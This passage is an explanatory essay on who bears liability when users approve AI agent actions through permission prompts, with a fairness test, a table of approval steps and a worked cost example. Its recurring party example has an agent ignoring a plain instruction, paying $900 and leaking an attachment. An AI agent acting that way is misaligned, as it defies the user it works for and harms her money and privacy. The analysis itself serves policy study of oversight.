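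These ideas suggest testing any step that asks something of the user by whether it lowers the chance of harm and whether she had the information, power and time to use it. If the step meets both conditions, it is fair to hold her responsible for part of what follows. If it doesn't, and the company or the law still treats it as her decision, the step mainly shifts liability to her.

| Step | Does it lower the chance of harm? | Information, power and time? | Fair to hold the user responsible? |
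| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt shows the date, price and attachment before payment | Probably; people caught more with fuller prompts | All three | Yes, for what it shows |
| Prompt shows only the price | For overpayment, but not for leaks | No information about the file | For the price, not the file |
| Fiftieth request of the day, to run "python3 setup.py" | Hardly | Power, but little information or time | No |
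| Watching live as the agent fills in a form | Unclear | Some information, a stop button and a few seconds | Only for obvious mistakes |
| Clause in the terms requiring the user to review actions | No, unless the product makes review possible | Depends on the product | Not because of the clause alone |
| Software approves the action without asking | Yes, if the software is good | None for that action | Only for the setting and instructions she chose |

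In the party example, the test gives different results for the payment and the leak. The user could see the date, could have stopped the payment by refusing, and was not rushed. It is fair to ask her to bear some of the $900, although the agent ignored a plain instruction and its maker could have put the date in the prompt. She had no information about the attachment, and whoever decided to leave it out of the prompt had far more control over the leak than she did.

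"Time" has to include attention, because otherwise almost any prompt that waits for an answer would count as giving users enough time. A company that knows its users click through long runs of prompts can't reasonably treat every click as a considered decision.

A numerical example illustrates the first half of the test. Suppose harmful actions would cost $10,000 in total, the company would have to pay if there were no prompt, and approving an action moves the loss to the user. If users catch a share c of the harmful actions, the prompt prevents c × $10,000 in losses and moves (1 − c) × $10,000 onto users.

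loss moved ÷ loss prevented = (1 − c) ÷ c

If users caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, the prompt would prevent $1,360 of the $10,000 in losses and shift $8,640 to users, or more than $6 for every dollar prevented. If they caught 75.8%, as people did with the most informative prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, it would prevent $7,580 and shift $2,420, or about 32 cents for every dollar prevented. The comparison is only illustrative because the two studies used very different tasks. The prompt prevents more losses than it shifts only if users catch more than half of the harmful actions.

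Today's consumer terms leave most of the loss with the user whether or not she approved the action. Any new rule on how approval affects liability would need careful drafting. If a court or legislature made "the user approved it" a complete defence, companies would gain from adding prompts even if nobody read them. If it made approval irrelevant, users would have less reason to read the prompts that do help.

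A compromise would be to count approval only for what the prompt displayed. That would require a reliable record, such as the signed approvals in Kodathala and colleagues' payment gateway. The record might show that she approved a payment for Sunday, which would weaken her claim for the $900. It would also show that the prompt never mentioned the guest list, which she could otherwise find very hard to prove.
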